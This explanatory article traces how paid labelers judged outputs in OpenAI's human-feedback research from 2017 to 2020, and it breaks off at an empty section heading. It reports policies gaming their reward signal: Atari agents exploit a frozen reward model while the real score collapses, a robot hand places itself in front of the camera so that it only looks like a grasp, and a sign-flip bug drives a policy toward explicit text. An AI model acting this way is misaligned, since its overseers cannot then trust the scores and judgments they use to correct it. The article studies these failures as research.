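# The Paid Labelers Behind OpenAI's Early Human-Feedback Research, 2017–2020

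## How comparisons train a model, and the contractors of 2017

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the first then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude all went through some version of this procedure, as Lang and Forré (2025) note in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

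OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, brought the method to modern neural networks in three papers between 2017 and 2020, the first written jointly with the London laboratory DeepMind. Paid people did most of the judging. The researchers called them contractors in the 2017 paper and labelers in the later ones, which is the better general word for anyone paid to judge model outputs. The finished model depends on their judgments, called comparisons, so it matters who the labelers were, what the researchers told them and how anyone checked their work.

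The 2017 project started from a problem in reinforcement learning, a technique in which a model, called the policy, tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Someone has to write the reward as a formula, and the formula can reward the wrong behavior. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a policy steering a boat in the game Coast Runners earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. According to a later summary by DeepMind (2020), the boat went in circles over the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

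For many goals, nobody knows how to write a reward formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can see whether a robot has done either task, but the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Demonstrating the task helps only if a human can perform it, which is doubtful when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The formula worked, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the flip as a lot less elegant than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to give.

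### The loop and its formula

Christiano and colleagues built a loop of three processes that run at the same time. The policy acts in a simulated environment, and the software cuts short clips from the recording. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The software then refits the reward model, a neural network that predicts how much reward each moment of behavior deserves, so that its predictions match the choices people have made. The policy trains on those predictions in place of a hand-written reward, its behavior changes, and the next clips show the new behavior. This is online collection: labels arrive while the policy trains, and they concern its newest outputs. (OpenAI later moved to batched collection, in which large rounds of labeling alternate with retraining.)

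The reward model saves human time. The policies being trained need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for anyone to watch. With a reward model scoring the policy's behavior, people judged less than 1% of it.

The reward model has to turn scores into predicted choices, and for this the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise preferences. Add up the predicted reward over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. Then

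$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the totals. It gives 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference in points between two players to predict who wins. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

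People also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or looking away, on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A random answer favors clip 1 half the time, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, and the 73% for a gap of 1 drops to about 71%. The adjustment matters more when the predicted gap is large. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of 10 and the labeler picks the worse clip by accident. Under the plain formula, that choice had a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the fitting procedure would change the reward model sharply to accommodate it. Under the adjusted formula, the choice had a probability of 5%, so one mistake has a limited effect. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) draws the same distinction for robotics, between Bradley–Terry noise, which falls mainly on close comparisons, and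 mistakes made at a constant rate, which affect easy and hard comparisons alike and produce labels that no reward function can explain.

The formula also helps in interpreting an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same output. Two people who choose blindly between two options agree 50% of the time, so a rate of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. With four options, blind agreement falls to 25%, and 75% is two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Agreement also depends on how close the options are. Two careful labelers who both behave exactly as the adjusted formula predicts will agree only about 59% of the time on a pair with a gap of 1, and about 90% of the time on a pair with an enormous gap. A low rate can therefore mean that the labelers were poor or that the options were close. Christiano and colleagues published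 no agreement rate, either among their labelers or between labelers and researchers. They judged the labels by how well the resulting policy performed.

### What the labelers did all day

An appendix to the paper contains the instructions to the labelers, which are informal. Labelers signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened the web addresses the researchers had sent, and saw one pair of clips after another. Those working on Atari video games were first to play the game themselves for five minutes, since short clips make it hard to tell what a game is about. Labelers could start up to ten minutes early or late for the robotics tasks, and up to thirty for Atari. If the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, they were to message "@tom" on Slack, presumably Tom Brown, a co-author.

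Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and labelers took three to five seconds on average to answer. They used the arrow keys to choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", and the software discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". For the Atari tasks, labelers were instructed to choose "can't tell" only when they were truly confused.

A sentence or two described each task. For BeamRider, a shooting game, the full instructions were to shoot enemy ships (good) and not get shot (very bad). Some of the robotics instructions were more detailed. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its center to move to the right, and height was used only to break ties. For Reacher, a robot arm had to keep a green dot near a red one, and the researchers specified that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout.

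One rule applied throughout: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Labelers were to give an agent no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. This suits the formula, which adds up only the reward within the clip. An experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives some support to this kind of coaching. The researchers trained some participants to compare clips by total reward and others by regret, roughly how far the behavior falls short of the best available. Trained participants' answers fitted the corresponding formula significantly better than those of an untrained control group. However, the participants had also learned the task's true reward function, which labelers in practice never see.

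OpenAI released the interface as open-source code under the name RL-Teacher. The release included a reward model, example policies and a web app for giving feedback, and OpenAI said the code came to under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the policies. In the documentation's worked example, the policy first moves at random, and training pauses until a person has labeled 175 pairs of clips. The program then requests a new comparison every few seconds. If a clip fails to load, the user can press "can't tell" to skip it.

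Little else about the labelers is on record. Christiano and colleagues thank four of them by name (Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards and Heather Tran) "and other contractors". They do not report how many labelers they used, how they found them, whether they tested them first or what they paid them.

A footnote in the paper estimates that 5,000 labels take roughly five hours of work, which "at US minimum wage" comes to about $36. Readers sometimes take this as evidence of what the labelers were paid, but the researchers were comparing the cost of human time with the cost of computing, about $25 per Atari run, to argue that there was little left to gain from economizing on labels. The federal minimum wage was then $7.25 an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page, so five hours comes to $36.25. Five hours is also a fast pace, at 3.6 seconds a label with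 no waiting. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which the same work takes nearly seven hours and costs $48.

Comparisons are cheap but carry little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that they yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Dario Amodei, an author of both papers, suggested in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* that people might instead give feedback in words or point to the part of the screen that shows good behavior.

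### Results, by who gave the labels

To judge the value of human labels, the researchers compared them with simulated labels from a program that knew each clip's true score and always preferred the clip with the higher score. Each simulated curve in the paper averages five runs for robotics or three for Atari, while each human curve is a single run. The researchers report that training on a learned reward varies a good deal from run to run, so small differences between the human and simulated curves mean little.

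| Task | Who gave the human labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Ant, Pendulum, Double-pendulum | Paid labelers | 700 each |
| Reacher, Cheetah | An author | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | Paid labelers | 5,500 each |
| Backflip (Hopper) | Authors | 900 |
| Moving on one leg (Half-Cheetah) | Authors | 800 |
| Staying level with other cars (Enduro) | Authors | about 1,300 |

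Human labels did well on the robotics tasks, where they ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient. They were clearly better in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the guide told labelers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hand-written reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage in Ant therefore owes at least as much to the researchers' instruction as to the labelers' judgment.

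The Atari experiments went less smoothly. Human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the possible causes were mistakes, inconsistency between different labelers working on the same run, and the uneven pace at which labels came in. The design called for 500 comparisons at the start and then a steadily falling rate, so that labels would cover every stage of the policy's development. But people who work in time slots deliver labels in bursts, and each burst covers the policy only at that stage. The one visible sign of this is in the robotics results, where Christiano and colleagues blamed the irregular progress of the Hopper run on a single labeler who departed from the schedule. The three causes otherwise remain guesses, since no experiment separated them, and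 the list does not appear in the version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings.

The clearest failure was Qbert, a game of hopping between blocks to change their color. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that the clips may have been too short and confusing to judge, in which case the problem was more with the clips than with the labelers.

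In Enduro, a driving game, training on the labelers' judgments worked better than the standard method. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a point to learn from, and a program that counts only points has the same trouble. The labelers tended to reward any progress toward overtaking, although their guide said only to pass as many cars as possible and not get passed.

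The novel behaviors at the bottom of the table drew the most attention, but the publicity claimed more than the evidence supported. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) said that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough to train the system, even in new behaviors such as backflips. The introduction to the conference version of the paper makes a similar claim. Yet the paper also states that its authors gave the feedback for the backflip and the other novel behaviors. They knew the algorithm and had chosen the goal. The instructions to labelers include an entry for the Enduro variant, so perhaps someone planned to give them that task, but the paper reports no results from paid labelers on tasks that lacked a score to check them against, which are the tasks the method exists for.

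### Labels that stop too soon

The researchers got poor results when they gathered all the labels at the start of training, which suggests that a project needs its labelers for longer than that. They used simulated labels in this test, so human error played no part. In Pong, policies trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

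Early clips show only what an unskilled policy does. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no label covers, where the reward model has to extrapolate and sometimes predicts far too much reward. Training then pushes the policy toward the behavior that the model overrates. If people keep labeling new clips during training, someone sees the odd behavior and chooses the other clip, and the next refit of the reward model removes the reward for it.

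Ibarz and colleagues found the same thing in a different experiment. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. The frozen models did not significantly help learning in any of the games. In three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the policy exploited loopholes in the reward model, and predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed. They saw lasting exploitation of this kind only when the reward model was frozen.

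### The hand in front of the ball

Continuing supervision works only if the person can see what is wrong. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a policy that was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand learned to place the hand between the object and the camera. This only looked like a grasp, but the evaluators approved it. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

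Lang and Forré describe the case as one of mistaken belief. The evaluators rightly wanted a grasp, but they rewarded the behavior because they wrongly thought they saw one. The usual remedies for bad labels would therefore have failed. A second labeler watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake, producing a high agreement rate, and a thousand more comparisons would have reinforced the wrong behavior. Lang and Forré propose, at least in theory, modeling what the evaluator believes and crediting the feedback to the behavior the person thought had occurred. OpenAI took the simpler course of correcting the belief with the white lines.

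### How noisy the labels were

Ibarz and colleagues came closest to measuring labelers' mistakes, which had only been assumed in the 2017 paper. They trained policies on nine Atari games, six of them from the earlier study. Each policy started from recordings of an expert player and was then improved through comparisons. Most runs used simulated labels. For the human runs, they hired contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning and told them, as in 2017, to judge only the outcome they could see in the clip. A full run took 6,800 labels and a reduced one 3,400, and people labeled new clips about every six hours.

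Human labels worked better than simulated ones only in BeamRider. The two were similar in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Labeling mistakes were part of the explanation. The researchers estimated that 5% to 10% of labels in the human-labeled runs were wrong. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random implies that about 5% are wrong, since half of random answers are right by chance. To test the effect of such mistakes, the researchers trained again on simulated labels with errors added at various rates. At 5% to 10%, performance hardly fell in most games but fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few pairs of clips give the reward model useful information.

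That 5–10% figure can't be assumed to hold for other work. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports the same kind of check on two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand, where the labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time, worse than chance. Errors that depend on what the clip shows, as with the robot hand and its camera, are also harder to handle than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods built to tolerate noise do well when every label has the same chance of being flipped, in one case at rates of up to 30%.

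The rest of the shortfall came from labelers wanting something other than the game's score, rather than from mistakes on their part. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball above scoring points, and the resulting reward sometimes favored dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalize death, and the policy became passive. The 2017 instructions had told Atari labelers that a clip showing the agent's death is "definitely bad", and had put hitting the ball first among the aims of Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues do not report whether their labelers worked from the same instructions. If they did, some of what looks like human misjudgment came from labelers following those instructions.

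## 2019: outsourced labelers and models that learned to copy

Two years after the Atari work, OpenAI applied the method to written language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages to continue text, and trained it further on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive, happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM). Both datasets include human-written reference summaries, which are the posters' own for Reddit and highlights for the news articles.

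Labelers now read a text and picked the best of four outputs. Reading a text takes far longer than watching a two-second clip, and a choice among four outputs yields more information per reading. The reward model's formula extends easily to four options. The predicted chance that a labeler picks an option is e raised to that option's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. An option that scores 1 point above three equally scored rivals has a predicted 48% chance of being picked.

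The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information, but found it hard to tell good labelers from bad. Two good labelers often used the scale differently. When most scores were 7 or 8, labelers could pass the checks with simple strategies. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's changing output.

The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the trained policy to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, and using 20,000 comparisons did no better. It also made no difference whether labelers compared the original model's outputs or the policy's newest ones. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, and collecting labels online, as the policy trained, seemed to help. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with labels collected up front about 65%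 of the time.

### The penalty for drifting

A policy that chases a reward model's score can abandon ordinary language. When the researchers trained one for positive sentiment with no restraint, using a program in place of labelers, it produced strings of cheerful adverbs. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the text, y the output and r the reward model's score. The fraction compares the policy's (π) probability of producing that output with the original model's (ρ). Its logarithm, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The number β sets the penalty's strength.

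For news summaries, β was 0.1. If the policy makes some summary 100 times as likely as GPT-2 did, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.46. The researchers had scaled the reward model to give GPT-2's outputs scores with a standard deviation of 1, so the summary has to score about half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty.

The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's predictions are valid. In the style tasks, the researchers asked labelers to judge style and also relied on the penalty, rather than the labelers, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

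### What the labelers were told

The instructions for each task fit in a few lines. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that was not in the text or, for news articles, a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article. Nothing in the instructions discouraged copying, and the rule about quotations made copying the safe choice. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told labelers to penalize redundancy, but the instructions in their appendix do not mention it. Labelers may have learned this rule from the roughly 100 example comparisons the researchers supplied.

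OpenAI sent those examples to Scale AI, a data-labeling company that recruited and managed the labelers. In 2017 a labeler with a problem could message a researcher on Slack, whereas in 2019 OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four options and received a number from 0 to 3 indicating the labeler's choice.

### How Scale checked the work

Scale began by teaching the task to a small group of labelers it already trusted. They answered a large set of questions built from the original GPT-2's outputs, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed as benchmarks with a known answer. Scale then opened the work to freelancers and hid the benchmarks among the real questions. Software continually estimated each freelancer's reliability and adjusted how often that person received a benchmark. Scale removed freelancers who did badly. It also occasionally compared answers with a few labels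 from the researchers.

The method can catch someone who clicks at random. It is worse at catching a mistaken standard, because the right answer to most benchmarks was whatever Scale's trusted labelers had agreed on. If those labelers shared a habit that the researchers would have rejected, freelancers with the same habit would have passed. Questions on which several people agree are also likely to be easier, whereas much of the training data consisted of close calls.

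The speed of online collection made the checking harder. Labels typically came back in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during a run. Scale was therefore still assessing freelancers as their answers went to OpenAI. By the time it identified a bad labeler, some of that person's labels might already have affected the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

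The benchmarks also became easier to spot. At the start of a run, real questions and benchmarks both came from the original GPT-2 and looked the same. As the policy changed, the real questions looked less and less like the benchmarks, which stayed fixed. A freelancer who noticed could have taken care over the benchmarks and rushed the rest. Ziegler and colleagues do not report that anyone did, but even an honest freelancer's benchmark score became an increasingly poor measure of their work on the real questions.

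In a November 2019 blog post, Scale AI wrote that it was already labeling millions of items a day, but that OpenAI's tasks were subjective and had to come back too fast for labelers to check each other's work. Its solution was the automatic system for finding benchmarks. A summary on a case-study website, *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, gives the required pace as about 5,000 labels an hour and credits the system with filtering out low-quality and malicious workers. At that pace, 60,000 labels would take twelve hours. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, some of them secondhand, and they include no error rate. OpenAI's researchers were less satisfied and named data quality as the main limit on their results.

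The researchers blamed online collection for making the problem worse, which is plausible but untested. They had expected online collection to be crucial, so they used the same fast turnaround even for labels gathered up front and had no slowly collected labels for comparison.

### How often people agreed

Five different labelers answered 5% of all questions. After the project, the researchers took 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, and two authors of the paper answered each one. They estimated the following agreement rates:

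| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2% | 46% ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5% | 38% ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5% | 61% ± 5% |

The paper's main text gives different numbers for how often authors agree with labelers: 38% on sentiment and 46% on TL;DR. In the table, those are the figures for pairs of labelers, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

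Even the authors, who knew exactly what they wanted, agreed with each other only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The questions were so hard that no quality control could have brought the labelers to 90% agreement. But the labelers also fell well short of the authors' level. On TL;DR, agreement between an author and a labeler was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

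If labelers were less careful than the authors but had the same idea of a good answer, an author should agree with a labeler more often than two labelers agree with each other. This was true for sentiment. For TL;DR, labelers agreed with each other more often than with an author, as one would expect if they shared a standard that the authors did not. The evidence is weak, because the gap is 8 points and one of the two figures has a margin of 5. The check also covered only outputs from the original GPT-2, so it did not measure agreement late in training, when the summaries looked very different.

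### Summaries that copied

By the end of training, the summarizing policy was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The table shows OpenAI's figures on copying and the results of an accuracy check. For the check, the authors read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted those that made only statements supported by the text.

| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
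|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1.1% | 3.3% | no count given | no count given |
| Original GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, then trained on 60,000 comparisons | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on 60,000 comparisons only | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

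(In their text, Ziegler and colleagues put the accuracy of the last model at 90% and 95%, but the counts work out to 87% and 97%.)

The policy copied selectively. On news articles, it opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a throwaway label such as "Winner:". The researchers called such models "smart copiers", but could not attribute this skill to the labelers or the reward model because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

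For each pair of models, three labelers compared summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The only simple baseline the policy did not beat was lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the text. Lead-3 won 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

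The researchers offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, whereas the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged separate statements. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally, and because those summaries were accurate, labelers picked them and training reinforced copying.

Even with a KL penalty, training could make a rare behavior common. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the original probability of each output by e raised to r/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, a 1-point advantage in reward multiplies a summary's odds relative to another by about 22,000. Real training doesn't fully reach this optimum, but a modest, consistent preference for copied sentences would be enough to make copying the norm.

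This explanation accounts only for victories over inaccurate summaries. A person who wants accuracy has no reason to prefer copied sentences to an accurate summary in someone's own words. Yet labelers preferred both the policy and lead-3 to the reference summaries by wide margins. OpenAI reported that its researchers disagreed with the labelers and found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

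The second explanation is that labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is fair, so labelers who want to work fast can choose whichever summary copies. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize this behavior, partly because online collection had made quality control harder.

The shortcut fits the results, but the researchers inferred it from those same results. They report no interviews with labelers, no timings and no test that compared accurate paraphrases with copied sentences. The reference summaries come closest to such a test, but nobody published a count of how many were accurate. Length is another possible explanation. The policy's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the researchers do not mention controlling for length when they compared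 them with the reference summaries. A longer summary can cover more of the important points, as the instructions asked.

Later evidence weakens the case for a shortcut on news articles but strengthens it on Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labelers trained by the researchers also preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DM reference summaries, and that the researchers generally agreed with those judgments when they checked them. So a preference for copied news sentences can be reasonable. On TL;DR, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labelers, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries on 97% of posts. The comparison is not exact because the two projects filtered the Reddit data differently, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to accuracy alone.

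### Marking their own homework

Ziegler and colleagues called the 96% figure worrisome, though it would normally count as a triumph over human writers. The people who judged the finished policy came from the same Scale workforce that had trained it, a kind of evaluation the paper describes as "perilous". Training pushes a policy toward whatever its labelers reward, including output that exploits their quirks and shortcuts. If the same people then judge the result, that output raises its score. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned what these labelers choose, whether or not they chose well.

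ROUGE is an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. The policy trained on comparisons alone had a lower ROUGE score than the model that had only imitated reference summaries, but labelers preferred the policy 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news. ROUGE can't show which model was better, since it rewards resemblance to the reference summaries, which labelers disliked.

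As another check, the researchers routinely judged the summaries themselves during the project. But they were uneasy about publishing judgments of their own work, so they published only the accuracy counts. They also included samples of the models' output so that readers could decide for themselves.

### The flipped sign

The project's strangest failure happened even though the labelers followed their instructions. While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained toward what labelers liked least. Normally this would produce gibberish, because reversing the whole formula also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for abandoning natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which canceled that effect, so the policy kept writing fluent English while its training pushed it toward the lowest possible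 score.

The sentiment instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. Labelers had to pick the best of four options, so they had no way to object when all four were explicit. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

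Ziegler and colleagues suggested adapting Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers signal a problem and halt production, so that any labeler could stop a training run that had gone wrong. The idea assumes that labelers notice trouble before the researchers do, which is fairly likely during online collection, when people read the policy's newest outputs around the clock. They do not say whether any labeler on that run tried to complain, or whether Scale had a channel for complaints.

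### Slower batches and clearer questions

Up-front collection had given worse summaries, and online collection had made the software hard to debug and the labelers hard to check. The researchers decided to move to batched collection, keeping the reward model fixed during each round of training and refitting it between rounds on all the labels so far. This would give Scale, or anyone else, time to check the labels before they had any effect. But a policy can exploit a fixed reward model until the next batch, as Ibarz and colleagues had seen in Atari games, so training can't be split into too few rounds.

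More time helps catch careless labelers, but it helps less with honest ones who weigh things differently. The instructions did not say whether an accurate summary that left out the main point was worse than a complete one that got a name wrong. Averaging more labels would reduce the noise, but it would still be hard to tell a bad labeler from one with different priorities.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed that, where possible, labelers instead be asked what is wrong with a summary or how they would correct it. Two labelers who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one, which makes their work easier to check. The researchers did not try this in 2019, but it might have exposed the copying problem sooner, since a labeler could not have explained what was wrong with a good reference summary just by checking whether its sentences appeared in the article.

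## 2020: labelers hired, trained and consulted by the researchers

OpenAI later wrote that labelers in its 2019 summarization project had often given high ratings to summaries its researchers thought were average, and that the trained models reflected this. In response, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in batches for the next summarization project, and they trained and supervised the labelers directly instead of leaving this to a vendor.

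The researchers recruited labelers on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and through two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Scale still supplied workers, but the researchers now decided who was good enough. OpenAI says it hired about 80 labelers and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged, but it did not disclose the rate. Hourly pay removes one reason to rush, although labelers still had to meet a minimum speed to be kept on. The paper thanks 36 of them by name.

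Twenty-one labelers answered an optional, anonymous survey. Thirteen were women, and 18 had at least an undergraduate degree. Americans made up 45% and Filipinos 30%. Because only about a quarter of the workforce chose to answer, these figures are a rough guide at best. The 2017 and 2019 papers give no such information.

### From trial comparisons to video calls

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, talked through the disagreements, and drafted instructions for everyone else. Stiennon and colleagues write in an appendix that the procedure became stricter as the project went on.

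New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough moved on to the main labeling work, on a website OpenAI had built for it.

On the site, labelers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Someone who has just read the post can fill gaps in a vague summary without noticing, so this step exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Labelers then read the post and compared two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was. They could also explain a choice or object to a question.

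People use such scales differently, which was one reason the 1-to-10 ratings OpenAI tried in 2019 failed. This time the researchers calculated a separate cutoff for each labeler, above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. They treated labels above the cutoff as reliable and used them to choose between reward models.

Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to see who disagreed with whom, and showed labelers the disagreements to help them improve. The researchers also occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to compare each labeler's judgment with their own. Labelers could ask questions and discuss hard cases with one another in a chat room, or come to office hours. Some had one-on-one video calls about points of disagreement. The researchers kept good labelers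 for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

The researchers also watched for drift in the labelers' standards. Most batches included comparisons between the reference summaries and summaries from a model trained only to imitate them. If labelers began to favor one side more often than before, their standards had probably changed. The rate at which they preferred each side stayed roughly constant. This check would have missed a growing tolerance for some quirk of the newer policies, because the comparisons included no summaries from those policies.

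The instructions were fuller than in 2019 and listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Essence meant representing the post well. Ranking it above accuracy partly settled a choice that the 2019 instructions had left open, but the researchers also told labelers that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another.

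One hard case concerned a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not quite said. The second accurately mentioned her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

### Agreement, before and after correcting for chance

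On summaries from a model trained to imitate those written by Reddit users, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The margins are standard errors, so the four-point difference could be due to chance.

The weakest labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy. The best labelers reached about 85% on the easiest pairs, in which one summary was the reference. Stiennon and colleagues estimate agreement across the whole training set at 73% ± 3%.

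Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion could settle much of their disagreement, such as when one of them had overlooked a detail or left a priority unstated. But they may also have persuaded each other, so the 95% doesn't show that the agreed answers were right.

Taking the majority choice of three labelers also raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The majority would have reached 81% if the three had disagreed with the researchers independently, and equally often on every pair. The lower figure suggests that they tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. The researchers still usually bought only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

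These rates look far better than those of 2019, but labelers then chose among four summaries and now chose between two. The usual correction is

$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

where p is the agreement rate and c the rate expected from blind choice. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Neither paper makes this correction. The corrected figures below are a new calculation from the published rates for Reddit posts.

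| Who is compared | 2020 rate | 2020, corrected | 2019, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |
| Two researchers | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Two labelers | 68.6% ± 1.7% | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.03 |

Agreement between labelers and researchers tripled from 2019 to 2020, while agreement among researchers stayed near 0.47. In 2019, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which hinted that they had their own standard. In 2020, they agreed with the researchers more than with each other, as one would expect if they applied the researchers' standard a little less consistently than the researchers did.

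The size of the jump calls for some caution because the two projects used different posts and models. In 2020 the researchers also left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removed many close calls and raised the agreement rate. They had trained labelers to agree with them and dismissed those who didn't, so some of the increase comes from selection.

The correction is imperfect because picking the best of four summaries is harder than picking the better of two. If one summary scores 1 point above each rival, and two people choose with the probabilities given by the reward model's formula, their corrected agreement is 0.21 with two options but only 0.09 with four. The change from four options to two could therefore account for much of the increase. But it should also have raised the researchers' agreement with each other, unless the summaries they compared were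 closer in quality in 2020. It is safer to compare the two groups within each year. Labelers' agreement with researchers was about a third of the researchers' agreement with each other in 2019 and at least equal to it in 2020.

### What the trained policies gained

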